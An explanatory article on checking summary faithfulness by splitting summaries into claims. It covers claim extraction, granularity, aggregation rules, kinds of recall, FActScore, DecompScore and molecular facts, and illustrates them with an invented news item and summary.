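# Splitting summaries into claims to check their faithfulness, and what claim extraction leaves out

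## How a summary is checked claim by claim

Automatic summarization uses a computer program, today usually a large language model, to write a shorter version of a document. The summary can read well and still contain statements that the document does not support. Researchers call a summary faithful when the document supports what it says. A common way to measure faithfulness is to split the summary into short statements, called claims, check each one against the source, and combine the results into a verdict or a score. Researchers use the same method to check machine-written biographies and chatbot answers against an encyclopaedia or the web, and much of the evidence about the method comes from those texts rather than from summaries.

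### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, so a true statement can still be unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A journalist's summary and a model's summary both correctly put the election in 2016, but the article never mentions the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, and they were willing to accept such additions where they improve the summary. However, more than 90% of the material their models added from outside the article was wrong. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in the article.

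Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, defined the distinction formally. Let D be the source document, E general knowledge of the world, and s a sentence of the summary. The source supports s if D alone implies s, and contradicts s if D implies that s is false. If D does not imply s but D and E together do, s is "Out-Dependent", meaning that it needs outside knowledge. If D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not imply it, s is fabricated. In their example of outside knowledge, a source reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary follows from the source only if the reader knows that the green jacket is awarded for winning the Masters. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences and found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-5, still produced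 unfaithful sentences about 6% of the time, while about 9% of sentences, averaged over models, needed outside knowledge. Whether a checker accepts outside knowledge can therefore change a score as much as the outright errors do.

Leaving things out does not make a summary unfaithful. The annotation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent with the source even if it omits some or all of the specific details.

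### The four steps

Take an invented newspaper item:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Pier Street swimming pool, citing cracks that engineers found in its roof in March. Repairs would cost £2 million. Two hundred residents had signed a petition to keep the pool open.

And an invented summary, nearly as long as the item so that there is something to check:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the Pier Street pool because engineers had found cracks in its roof. Repairs would cost £3 million, and 200 residents had signed a petition against the closure. The decision shows the hard choices that small towns face.

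The summary has one false detail, the £3 million, and ends on a vague remark that the item neither makes nor rules out.

The first step is claim extraction, in which a person or, more often now, a language model following a written instruction (a prompt) turns the summary into a list of claims. Each claim has to make sense without its neighbours, so the extractor replaces "its roof" with "the roof of the Pier Street pool", a kind of rewriting known as decontextualization. Current prompts explicitly call for completeness. *MaxIM* (2026), which presents a method for summaries that grow as new text arrives, instructs the model to write self-contained sentences with one fact each and to omit no factual information. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which concerns documents that mix text and tables, instructs the model to extract every claim, including those that seem unimportant, repetitive or hard to verify,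 and to add no entity, cause or relation that the summary does not state. A model may fail to follow these instructions.

Next, the procedure looks for the part of the source that bears on each claim. *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) does this with an entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text implies another. The model compares the claim with every sentence of the source. The score for each pair is the probability that the sentence implies the claim minus the probability that it contradicts the claim, and the highest-scoring sentence becomes the match. A missing name in the source sentence can lower the score. For example, one claim was that the rugby player Billy Vunipola would return from injury, but the matching source sentence mentioned only a 24-year-old player, and the pair scored 0.6. FENICE therefore rescores the sentence with the name filled in. If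 the score stays below 0.8, it also compares the claim with five-sentence passages and the whole document, since some claims summarize several sentences.

Then a checker, which may be a person or a model, judges each claim against what the search found. The claim "Repairs would cost £3 million" fails because the search found "Repairs would cost £2 million". The claim about the petition passes. The remark about small towns is harder to judge. A strict checker will mark it as unsupported by the source, but a lenient one may accept it as a fair comment. Some annotators might put it in the separate "No-Fact" class that Ding and colleagues use for sentences with no factual content. Below, it counts as unsupported unless the extractor has dropped it.

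The last step combines the verdicts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, call the four stages decompose, retrieve, verify and aggregate. They study fact-checking, where retrieval means searching Wikipedia or Google. For a summary, the evidence is already in the source document, so retrieval only means finding the relevant passage.

### The same summary at three sizes

The description so far does not specify how large a claim should be. Granularity is the size of the unit that the checker judges, and the table shows the pool summary at three granularities. The left-hand column lists the claims by sentence. "Yes" means the source supports the claim.

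| By sentence | By clause | By single fact |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Pier Street pool because engineers had found cracks in its roof (yes) | The council voted on Tuesday to close the Pier Street pool (yes); engineers had found cracks in the pool's roof (yes) | The council voted to close a pool (yes); the pool is the Pier Street pool (yes); the vote was on Tuesday (yes); engineers had found cracks in the pool's roof (yes) |
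| Repairs would cost £3 million, and 200 residents had signed a petition against the closure (no) | Repairs to the pool would cost £3 million (no); 200 residents had signed a petition against the closure (yes) | The pool needs repairs (yes); the repairs would cost £3 million (no); residents had signed a petition (yes); the petition had 200 signatures (yes); the petition opposed the closure (yes) |
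| The decision shows the hard choices that small towns face (no) | The same claim (no) | The same claim (no) |

For the same summary, the share of supported claims, usually called the faithfulness score, is 1 in 3 by sentence, 3 in 5 by clause and 8 in 10 by single fact. The scores differ because one wrong figure makes a whole sentence unsupported in the first list, but only one of ten claims in the last.

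The two finer lists have also lost the word "because", which only the sentence list still contains. If the item had given some other reason for the closure, the clauses and the single facts would all have passed, and the false explanation would have gone unnoticed. Hu and colleagues count missing logical relationships of this kind among the errors that splitting introduces. The LOOMSUM prompt partly remedies this by having the extractor keep a figure and a piece of analysis in one claim when the summary explicitly connects them.

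A claim is called atomic if it states one fact and cannot usefully be split further, but authors set this limit in different places. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, consider the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits naturally into one claim per state, but an extractor could then derive "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that the search for atomic claims has no clear endpoint, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim.

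### Rules for combining verdicts

Each supported claim scores 1 and each unsupported claim scores 0. The strict rule takes the minimum of these scores, so one unsupported claim fails the whole summary. The averaging rule takes their mean.

| Granularity | Strict rule | Averaging rule | Averaging rule, closing remark dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Clause | 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
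| Single fact | 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

The strict rule gives the same verdict at every size in this example. If the summary had stated the price correctly, the verdict would have depended entirely on whether the extractor kept the closing remark.

The harmonic mean lies between the minimum and the arithmetic mean. For n claims with scores v₁ to vₙ, it is n divided by the sum of 1/v₁ to 1/vₙ, so low scores reduce it sharply. With verdicts of exactly 0 and 1 it behaves like the strict rule, because a single 0 brings it to 0. It is more useful when the checker returns degrees of confidence. Suppose the three good clauses about the pool score 0.9 each and the wrong price scores 0.1, with the closing remark dropped. The minimum is 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 2.8/4 = 0.70, and the harmonic mean is 4/(3/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 4/13.33 = 0.30. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, chose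 the harmonic mean for their work on Wikipedia sentences because they found the minimum too sensitive to single mistakes by the checker or the extractor. Hu and colleagues adopted it and call a text supported when the result is above 0.5. The pool summary would fail that test but would pass if the threshold were applied to the arithmetic mean.

Kamoi and colleagues' labels show how far the strict and averaging rules can diverge on real text. In one part of their data, the cited web pages supported 56% of the claims but only 33% of the full sentences, since a sentence needed support for all its claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, has a more striking case, although it concerns factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more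 likely to be correct than its predecessor's, yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The new model made more claims per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes measuring both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one.

Definitions of faithfulness generally imply the strict rule, but human annotators seem not to apply it consistently. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries, where each summary had a single human label. On two collections, the human labels correlated better with the mean of the sentence verdicts than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, the mean correlated better for three of the five. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful",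 and confirmed 61 as errors. Developers often rank automatic checkers by their agreement with human labels, so a checker that averages may rank higher because it is lenient in the same way as the annotators.

### Three meanings of recall

Recall is the share of the items a procedure should find that it does find. The word has at least three uses in this field, and the pool summary can illustrate all of them. Suppose the extractor returns the single-fact list without the closing remark.

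Extraction recall, also called coverage, is the share of the summary's content that appears among the extracted claims. The summary contains eleven items (the ten single facts plus the "because"), and the extractor returned nine of them, so recall is 9/11 = 0.82. Extraction precision is the share of extracted claims that the summary makes, here 9/9.

Error recall is the share of the summary's unfaithful content that the whole procedure flags. The summary had two unsupported items, the price and the closing remark, but only the price reached the checker, so error recall is 1/2 = 0.50.

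Content recall is the share of the source's important content that the summary includes. The newspaper item makes five points: the vote, the cracks that were the reason for it, their discovery in March, the £2 million and the petition. The summary includes the vote, the reason for it and the petition, so its content recall is 3/5 = 0.60.

Papers rarely specify which of these they measure. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), "recall" means extraction recall. Two authors read 15 long answers and found 3 claims missing beside 410 extracted ones, a recall of about 99.3%. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), "factual recall" is content recall, meaning how much of a reference set of relevant facts an answer covers. *UniSumEval* (2024) calls content recall in summaries "completeness", and *FineSurE* (2024) matches a list of key facts to the summary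 to show which ones are absent. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes and criticizes a cruder measure, which divides the number of supported facts in an answer by a target K and caps the result at 1. An answer with 20 supported facts and a target of 40 gets 0.5, whichever facts it left out. A high score on one type of measure is not evidence about the others.

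### Why the extraction step matters

In most procedures, the checker receives only the claims and not the summary, so anything the extractor drops goes unchecked. If the extractor had dropped the claim about the price as well as the closing remark, the pool summary would have scored 8/8 despite containing a wrong figure. Claims that the extractor invents can wrongly lower the score. If it had added a claim that the council will sell the site, which is in neither the summary nor the source, the score would have fallen from 8/9 to 8/10.

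In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) show how claim extraction can hide errors or add new ones, using an example sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. An extractor that returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" leaves out the false claims that he was French and a food critic, while one that adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer" introduces a new error. They then ran several extractors over the same set of machine-written biographies and computed FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of supported facts. The scores differed between extractors, but a reader who saw only the scores would have attributed the difference to the model that wrote the biographies. They propose checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding those that the sentence does not support. This removes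 many added claims but cannot detect omissions, because it checks only the claims that were extracted.

Kamoi and colleagues had crowd workers inspect the splits of 700 Wikipedia sentences. The claims completely covered 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the claims were correct. These rates are high, but they come from single sentences and don't show what kind of content goes missing. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter aircraft ends with the statement that the aircraft's success will depend on a variety of factors, including its performance in combat. An extractor designed to keep only verifiable statements dropped that ending. Another kept it as a string of vague claims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what it is a factor in.

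Researchers have responded to these difficulties in four ways. Some split a summary into the smallest possible claims, so that each verdict concerns one fact. Others prefer larger claims that keep their context, including the "because". A third group extracts only what a checker could verify and would drop the remark about small towns. The fourth checks the summary's own sentences or words without rewriting them. These groups disagree about how much a claim must contain to keep the summary's meaning, whether vague content needs a verdict, and whether having a model rewrite the summary helps to find more errors than it introduces.

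## The case for splitting into the smallest possible claims

A sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 facts, and that 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A checker who judges whole sentences can fail every mixed sentence, but then a biography with one wrong date in each sentence scores no better than one that is wrong throughout. The checker can instead add a label such as "partially supported", but annotators tend to disagree about when it applies. Min and colleagues therefore split sentences into claims small enough to be either right or wrong. In their example, two biographies score 66.7% and 10% with this method, although both would score 0 if every sentence had to be fully correct.

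Small units also show where an error is. When the pool summary is split into single facts, only the £3 million figure fails, whereas splitting it by sentence also fails the petition because it is in the same sentence. Small units should also make human judgements more consistent, because "does the source give this figure?" leaves less room for interpretation than "how faithful is this summary?" Summarization researchers were using small units for this purpose long before language models did the splitting.

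### From content units to clauses

The Document Understanding Conference ran a series of shared tests for summarization systems. In the early 2000s, its assessors compared each machine summary with one written by a person. For each clause-sized unit of the human summary, they estimated how much of its meaning the machine summary expressed, in steps of 20%. These estimates were unstable. Assessors repeated their own earlier judgement in only 82% of cases.

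Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the Pyramid method. An annotator compares several human summaries of the same documents and marks the content they share as summary content units. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, four summaries report that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, and three of them date the indictment to 1991, so the first unit has a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with that number of units. Nenkova and Passonneau annotated one set of summaries separately and reached an agreement of 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They declined to define a unit by its meaning and required only that it be no bigger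 than a clause.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, made the units smaller and called them atomic content units. For each sentence of a reference summary, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each further fact, repeating only as much of the main statement as the fact needed. Crowd workers then marked whether each unit was present in a machine summary, and the basic score was the share of units that were. Agreement among annotators was about 0.75, against 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections of human judgements.

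Both methods measure content recall, so they are evidence about small units in general rather than about faithfulness. They also take their units from human reference summaries. Liu and colleagues concede that different people would write different units, but argue that this should not bias comparisons because every system faces the same list. That argument doesn't apply to faithfulness checks, where the claims come from the summary under test. Each system gets its own list, so an uneven way of splitting can favour one system over another.

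Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, tested the use of small units to judge faithfulness itself. They surveyed 162 papers on long summaries. People had evaluated the summaries in 44 of these papers, and in 37 of the 44 they judged each summary as a whole. The researchers then compared whole-summary judgments with finer ones on 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories (SQuALITY) and some of biomedical articles (PubMed). Three annotators rated each whole summary on a scale. For the finer judgments, the researchers cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses, and three annotators marked each clause as faithful or not. Each annotator's score for a summary was the share of clauses they marked faithful. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

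| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The disagreement fell by almost half on average, and estimates based on the scores became more precise. On PubMed, the uncertainty in the correlation between automatic measures and human scores fell from 0.35 to 0.15. When annotators judged only a random half of the clauses, the summaries ranked in much the same order as with the full set, but the spread between annotators rose by 30–40%.

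Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging, since the mean of many yes-or-no answers varies less from person to person than a single rating does, even if each answer is just as uncertain. For SQuALITY, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different annotators, which may explain part of the larger drop there. Both approaches ranked the systems in the same order, so the finer one gave more confidence in the ranking without changing it. The experiment supports judging clauses rather than whole summaries, but it doesn't compare clauses with single facts, because Krishna and colleagues considered judging each name and number too expensive for long summaries.

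### How FActScore splits a text

Min and colleagues split text into atomic facts, which they define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They divide a biography into sentences and give each one to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts" and several worked examples. One example is a sentence about an actor's first film, The Moon is the Sun's Dream. Its facts include that he made his debut in it, that it is a film, and that it came out in 1992.

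If y is a biography, A the list of atomic facts in it and C the knowledge source, here Wikipedia, the score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) ÷ (number of facts in A).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it wrote, excluding cases where it declined to answer. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether C supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the pieces of information in C do not conflict or overlap. When human annotators checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the definition, the assumptions and the two steps of generating and validating facts.

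Annotators who labelled the same biographies agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the facts for the three systems, which supports the claim that small units are easy to judge. But about 70% of the disagreements that Min and colleagues analysed came from facts that were open to dispute. Annotators could differ even over a claim as small as "Chadwick Boseman was a producer", because he had produced one music video but was not known as a producer. Biographies were also chosen because they contain specific, objective statements, so a summary of an argument or a novel would probably have more disputable claims.

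Min and colleagues also tested whether atomic labels help to locate errors. They gave ChatGPT relevant Wikipedia passages and asked it to correct sentences from the biographies. In one condition it also received the list of atomic facts, each labelled true or false by a human. On ChatGPT's own biographies, the labels raised its score for finding the wrong words from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100, and its score for supplying the right ones from 16.8 to 28.3. The share of sentences it returned unchanged or declared free of errors fell from 37.3% to 3.9%. These gains are large, but they are relative to having no labels at all. Telling ChatGPT only that a sentence contained an error might have produced much of the same improvement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of making the labels atomic.

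### Comparing ways to split

Wanner and colleagues compared six ways of extracting claims from biographies that Min and colleagues had released. Each of 12 language models had written biographies of 500 people.

Three of the methods were prompts from earlier papers. One was the FActScore prompt. For another, Chen and colleagues used the same worked examples but told the model to "split the sentence as much as possible". The third, the WiCE prompt by Kamoi and colleagues, used its own examples, which produce larger claims. A fourth method gave the model the sentence and a grammatical analysis of it. The fifth, PredPatt, uses rules to extract verbs and the phrases attached to them, and a language model then turns the fragments into full sentences.

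Wanner and colleagues designed the sixth method themselves, taking their definition of "atomic" from philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts consist of a thing having a property or of things standing in a relation. To apply this to verbs, they used neo-Davidsonian semantics, which develops an idea of the philosopher Donald Davidson and treats an event as a thing with properties of its own. "NASA selected Collins in 1963" becomes

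∃e [selection(e) ∧ agent(e, NASA) ∧ object(e, Collins) ∧ time(e, 1963)],

or, in words, there was an event that was a selection, NASA carried it out, Collins was the one selected, and it happened in 1963. Each part can be true or false separately. Wanner and colleagues split the 21 example sentences from the FActScore work by hand along these lines and put the results in the prompt in place of the original splits.

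To compare the methods, they introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentence supports. A language model decides whether the sentence supports each claim, and a separate entailment model produced almost the same counts (a correlation of 0.998). The measure is meant to reward methods that split finely and leave little out, since these yield many claims, without counting claims the method invented. The table combines the main results with figures from the paper's appendix.

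| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Claims the sentence supports | FActScore, mean of 12 models | FActScore, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% | 56.1% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
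| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 54.8% |

On identical biographies, the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the method used to split them into claims, and GPT-4's ranged from 35.6% to 56.1%. With PredPatt, GPT-4 fell from first place among the 12 models to third, behind ChatGPT and the largest version of Alpaca, an early open model. After claims that the original sentence did not support were removed, the range was still 27.6% to 38.0%, so invented claims do not explain all of the variation.

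Most of the spread comes from PredPatt, however, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The averages for the other five methods are within 2.3 points of each other. The Russellian examples and the WiCE prompt both average 33.0%, although one produces more than twice as many claims as the other. In this experiment, badly formed claims changed the average far more than small ones did. GPT-4's score varied more across the five methods, with 5 points between the highest and lowest.

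The worked examples in the prompt affected the number of claims more than the instruction did. The FActScore prompt and Chen and colleagues' prompt share their examples, and they produced almost the same number of claims even though only one included an instruction to split as much as possible. Splitting those example sentences differently raised the count by about a third, while cutting the fixed examples from seven to one changed it by only 1.3 claims per biography. Someone who wants claims of a certain size therefore has to include examples of that size in the prompt, and readers can't tell how the text was split if a paper reports only the instruction.

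### The Hitchcock sentence

Wanner and colleagues also examined a sentence by GPT-4 about the film director Alfred Hitchcock. It gives the date and place of his death (April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California) and adds that he left a rich legacy of suspenseful and thrilling films, which still captivate and inspire both audiences and filmmakers. Their own split by hand has 15 claims:

- He died; the death was in April; it was on the 29th of a month; it was in 1980; it was in Bel-Air; Bel-Air is in California.
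- He left a legacy; the legacy is rich; it contains films; the films are suspenseful; the films are thrilling.
- The films captivate audiences; they captivate filmmakers; they inspire audiences; they inspire filmmakers.

If GPT-4 had written 1981, only the claim about the year would have failed in this list. Each of the five prompts kept the full date in a single claim, which would have failed without showing whether the day, month or year was wrong. The difference could be useful for automatic correction, but a person with the source open would see the wrong digit either way.

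The next table compares the lists from the five prompts with the hand-made one. The last column shows how many of the 15 items appear in each list, whether alone or inside a larger claim.

| Method | Claims | Items covered, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Russellian examples | 8 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 6 | 15 |
| FActScore prompt | 6 | 12 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 5 | 15 |
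| WiCE prompt | 5 | 14 |

The Russellian prompt produced the most claims, but it and the FActScore prompt covered the least of the sentence. Both reduced the last part to two claims, that the films captivate audiences and that they inspire filmmakers, and both dropped the word "rich". The prompt with the grammatical analysis kept everything by leaving that part whole. One sentence is not enough to rank the methods, but it shows how finer splitting can lose content. The two verbs and two objects make four combinations, so a model that splits them has to write out all four to keep what copying the phrase would preserve.

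### What DecompScore rewards

DecompScore would rank the Russellian list first because it has eight supported claims against five or six. The measure doesn't account for missing information, and it counts claims that repeat each other. The Russellian list has one claim that Hitchcock had a legacy and another that he left it behind. For a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, who earned two degrees in 1948, the same prompt produced one claim that he earned his degrees in 1948 and two more that repeat the year for each degree.

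The examples in the prompt may encourage redundant claims. The hand-made split of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins includes the claim that he was born before the year he took part in the Apollo 11 mission. The sentence implies this, so the claim would add a point to DecompScore, but no checker needs it. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal DecompScore for a passage is unknown, and they recommend reading samples of the claims alongside the score. They also argue that the FActScore from the best splitter is the most reliable estimate of a text's accuracy. Their experiments do not test this against human verdicts on the biographies, so the higher count is a reason to prefer the Russellian prompt only if its extra claims add new information.

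### Claims that depend on one another

An average over claims is easiest to interpret when each claim can fail separately, but small claims often can't. One worked example in the FActScore prompt splits the statement that NASA selected Collins in its third group of astronauts in 1963 into five claims. The first is "Collins became an astronaut", and each later claim repeats the previous one and adds a detail. If the year were wrong, only the last claim would fail, but if the group were wrong, the last four would fail, even though the text would contain one error in either case.

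Min and colleagues anticipated the problem and told human annotators to judge only what each claim added. Suppose a biography says someone won a Grammy in 2013 when the award was really an Academy Award. Annotators would fail the claim that he won a Grammy but pass the claim that he won a Grammy in 2013, because the year is right. They could also mark a fact as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier fact that had failed. The standard automatic checker receives some Wikipedia passages, one claim and the question "True or False?", none of which shows which part of the claim is new.

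The Russellian examples largely avoid this kind of accumulation. They put Collins's membership of the third group and the year of his selection in separate claims, so an error in one doesn't affect the other. Some dependence remains however small the claims are, because a claim about when an indictment happened presupposes that there was one. Nenkova and Passonneau noticed the same pattern in their content units, where the rarer of two related units usually depended on the more common one. They treated the units as independent anyway, partly because this made agreement easier to measure, and listed this assumption among the method's drawbacks.

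### Where splitting should stop

Splitting a summary into the smallest possible claims requires a definition of "smallest". Liu and colleagues call a fact atomic when splitting it further would no longer reduce ambiguity for annotators, but add in a footnote that a practical definition may be impossible. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) call atomicity subjective and ambiguous. Their example is a chatbot's statement that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and therefore has no king, which a checker could treat as one claim or two. They settled on one property or fact per claim.

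Metropolitansky and Larson derived the claim "California exists" from a sentence about plastic bag bans. It is a problem for all these definitions because it is short, states one fact and follows from the sentence. Wanner and colleagues partly solve this by not counting existence as a property. That rules out "California exists", but their hand-made splits still contain claims such as "She has work" and "His music has been described", which come close to merely asserting existence. The model also split less finely than the hand-made examples. Its list for the Hitchcock sentence has 8 claims, while the hand-made list has 15, so even with a philosophical definition and 21 demonstrations, the size of a claim still depended largely on the model.

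People and models also differ in how finely they split text, and in two studies annotators found the model's claims too small more often than too large. Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's claims with those of human annotators for 277 sentences from chatbot answers. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, or about 24%, with ChatGPT producing more claims for 48 of them and fewer for 18. For the other 211 sentences, the counts matched and the wording was close, with a word overlap of 0.88. The true difference may be larger, because the annotators edited automatic splits rather than splitting the sentences from scratch. The experts who revised InstructGPT's facts for Min and colleagues merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%.

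In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the question with a stricter definition. An atomic claim must state an indivisible fact about a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. It must also keep enough information to avoid ambiguity, be worth verifying, and make sense without its context. Annotators used this definition to write 4,956 claims from 500 long answers in Chinese. Models that received the definition but no examples rarely produced the same claims. The best of them had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 8 out of 100 for exact matches. A model trained on 350 of the annotated answers scored 41, or 66 when close paraphrases counted as matches.

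Exact matching is a harsh test, since two good claims can differ by a word. But the definition's requirements also conflict in a way that training cannot fix. Removing detail from a claim makes it less divisible but more ambiguous. "Hitchcock's death was on the 29th of a month" is very hard to divide further, but few people checking a summary would find it useful.

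## The case for larger claims that keep their context

Some researchers prefer larger claims to ones as bare as "Hitchcock's death was on the 29th of a month". They want each claim to be as small as possible without changing what the text said. If a statement depends on who did something, when or where it happened, why, or under what condition, the claim should include that detail. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which needs the words "In the US". Without them, a checker could fail the claim because another country has a different deadline. Larger claims would also keep the "because" in the pool summary.

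Conditions matter most in texts that give advice. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia et al., 2025) argues that existing methods suit biographies better than medical answers, which are often hypothetical or apply only to some patients. Its extractor keeps these conditions in the claims and produced up to three times as many valid claims as earlier methods. The higher count is evidence of better extraction, but it doesn't show that a checker finds more errors.

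Claims that keep their context still lose some information. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged true statements into deceptive stories. Both methods that check facts one at a time and language models that judged the whole text were vulnerable to these stories.

### Making a sentence stand alone

In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) required a rewritten sentence to stand alone and keep its original meaning. Kane and Schubert (2023) point out in *Get the gist?* that a sentence in a summary doesn't have to stand alone, since it can rely on the sentences around it.

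Gunjal and Durrett illustrate the process with a paragraph about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. One claim from it is "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". The claim already includes the event and the year, so only "She" depends on the paragraph. The extractor replaces "She" with the name, then checks whether the name could refer to someone else. If so, it adds just enough detail to identify the right person.

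| Version | Claim | What the checker has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | She was a medallist at the 1986 championships | Some woman won a medal |
| Name only | Ann Jansson was a medallist at the 1986 championships | Someone called Ann Jansson won a medal |
| Adequate | Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, was a medallist at the 1986 championships | The footballer won a medal |
| Overloaded | Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer who was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF, was a medallist at the 1986 championships | The footballer won a medal, had that birth date and played for that club |

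Evidence about a different Ann Jansson could support the first two versions, so a checker could miss an error. The overloaded version could fail the check just because a report on the championships doesn't give Jansson's date of birth.

Shared names are probably less of a problem for summaries, because the checker usually has only one source document. But a long source can mention two people with the same surname, and phrases such as "the plan" or "the second trial" still need context.

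### Molecular facts

Gunjal and Durrett call the adequate version a molecular fact and define it by two criteria. The first, decontextuality, requires the claim on its own to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original statement was in its context. The second, minimality, requires it to be the claim that the most documents fully support, out of all the rewritten claims that meet the first criterion. "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player" because more documents are likely to confirm it.

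This definition suits fact-checking against many documents. With a single source, E(m) contains either that document or nothing. The criterion then rules out added details that the source doesn't support, but it gives no basis for choosing between two details that the source supports.

Their method uses two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. The first instructs the model to identify the claim's subject and list any other people it can with the same name. In one worked example, a television commentator and a psychologist share the name Charles Osgood, so the model should choose profession as the distinguishing detail. In another, Ruth Bader Ginsburg needs no further identification. The second prompt provides the surrounding text and instructs the model to add the chosen kind of detail, which gives "Charles Osgood, the commentator".

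Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often added context overloads a claim. They rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers using two existing kinds of prompt, a simple one that allows generous additions and a stricter one from SAFE, a fact-checking system that uses web search. When a rewritten claim contained more than one fact, a model wrote an article that supported the original claim but left out one of the additions. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a compilation album, and the article gave the date without mentioning a compilation.

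After inspecting the claims that failed, Gunjal and Durrett judged that 9.6% of all claims from the simple prompt were overloaded, compared with 1.7% of those from SAFE's. At those rates, a biography with 40 claims would have about four overloaded claims with the simple prompt and fewer than one with SAFE's. They did not test their own method in this experiment.

The second experiment used machine-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. An automatic checker compared each of 726 claims with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with the subject's name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

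| Method | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims, not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three ways of adding context improved accuracy. The simple prompt did best overall. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, but the percentages imply that there were only about 116 of these, so the lead over the simple prompt was about six claims. More than 60% of the unsupported claims still passed.

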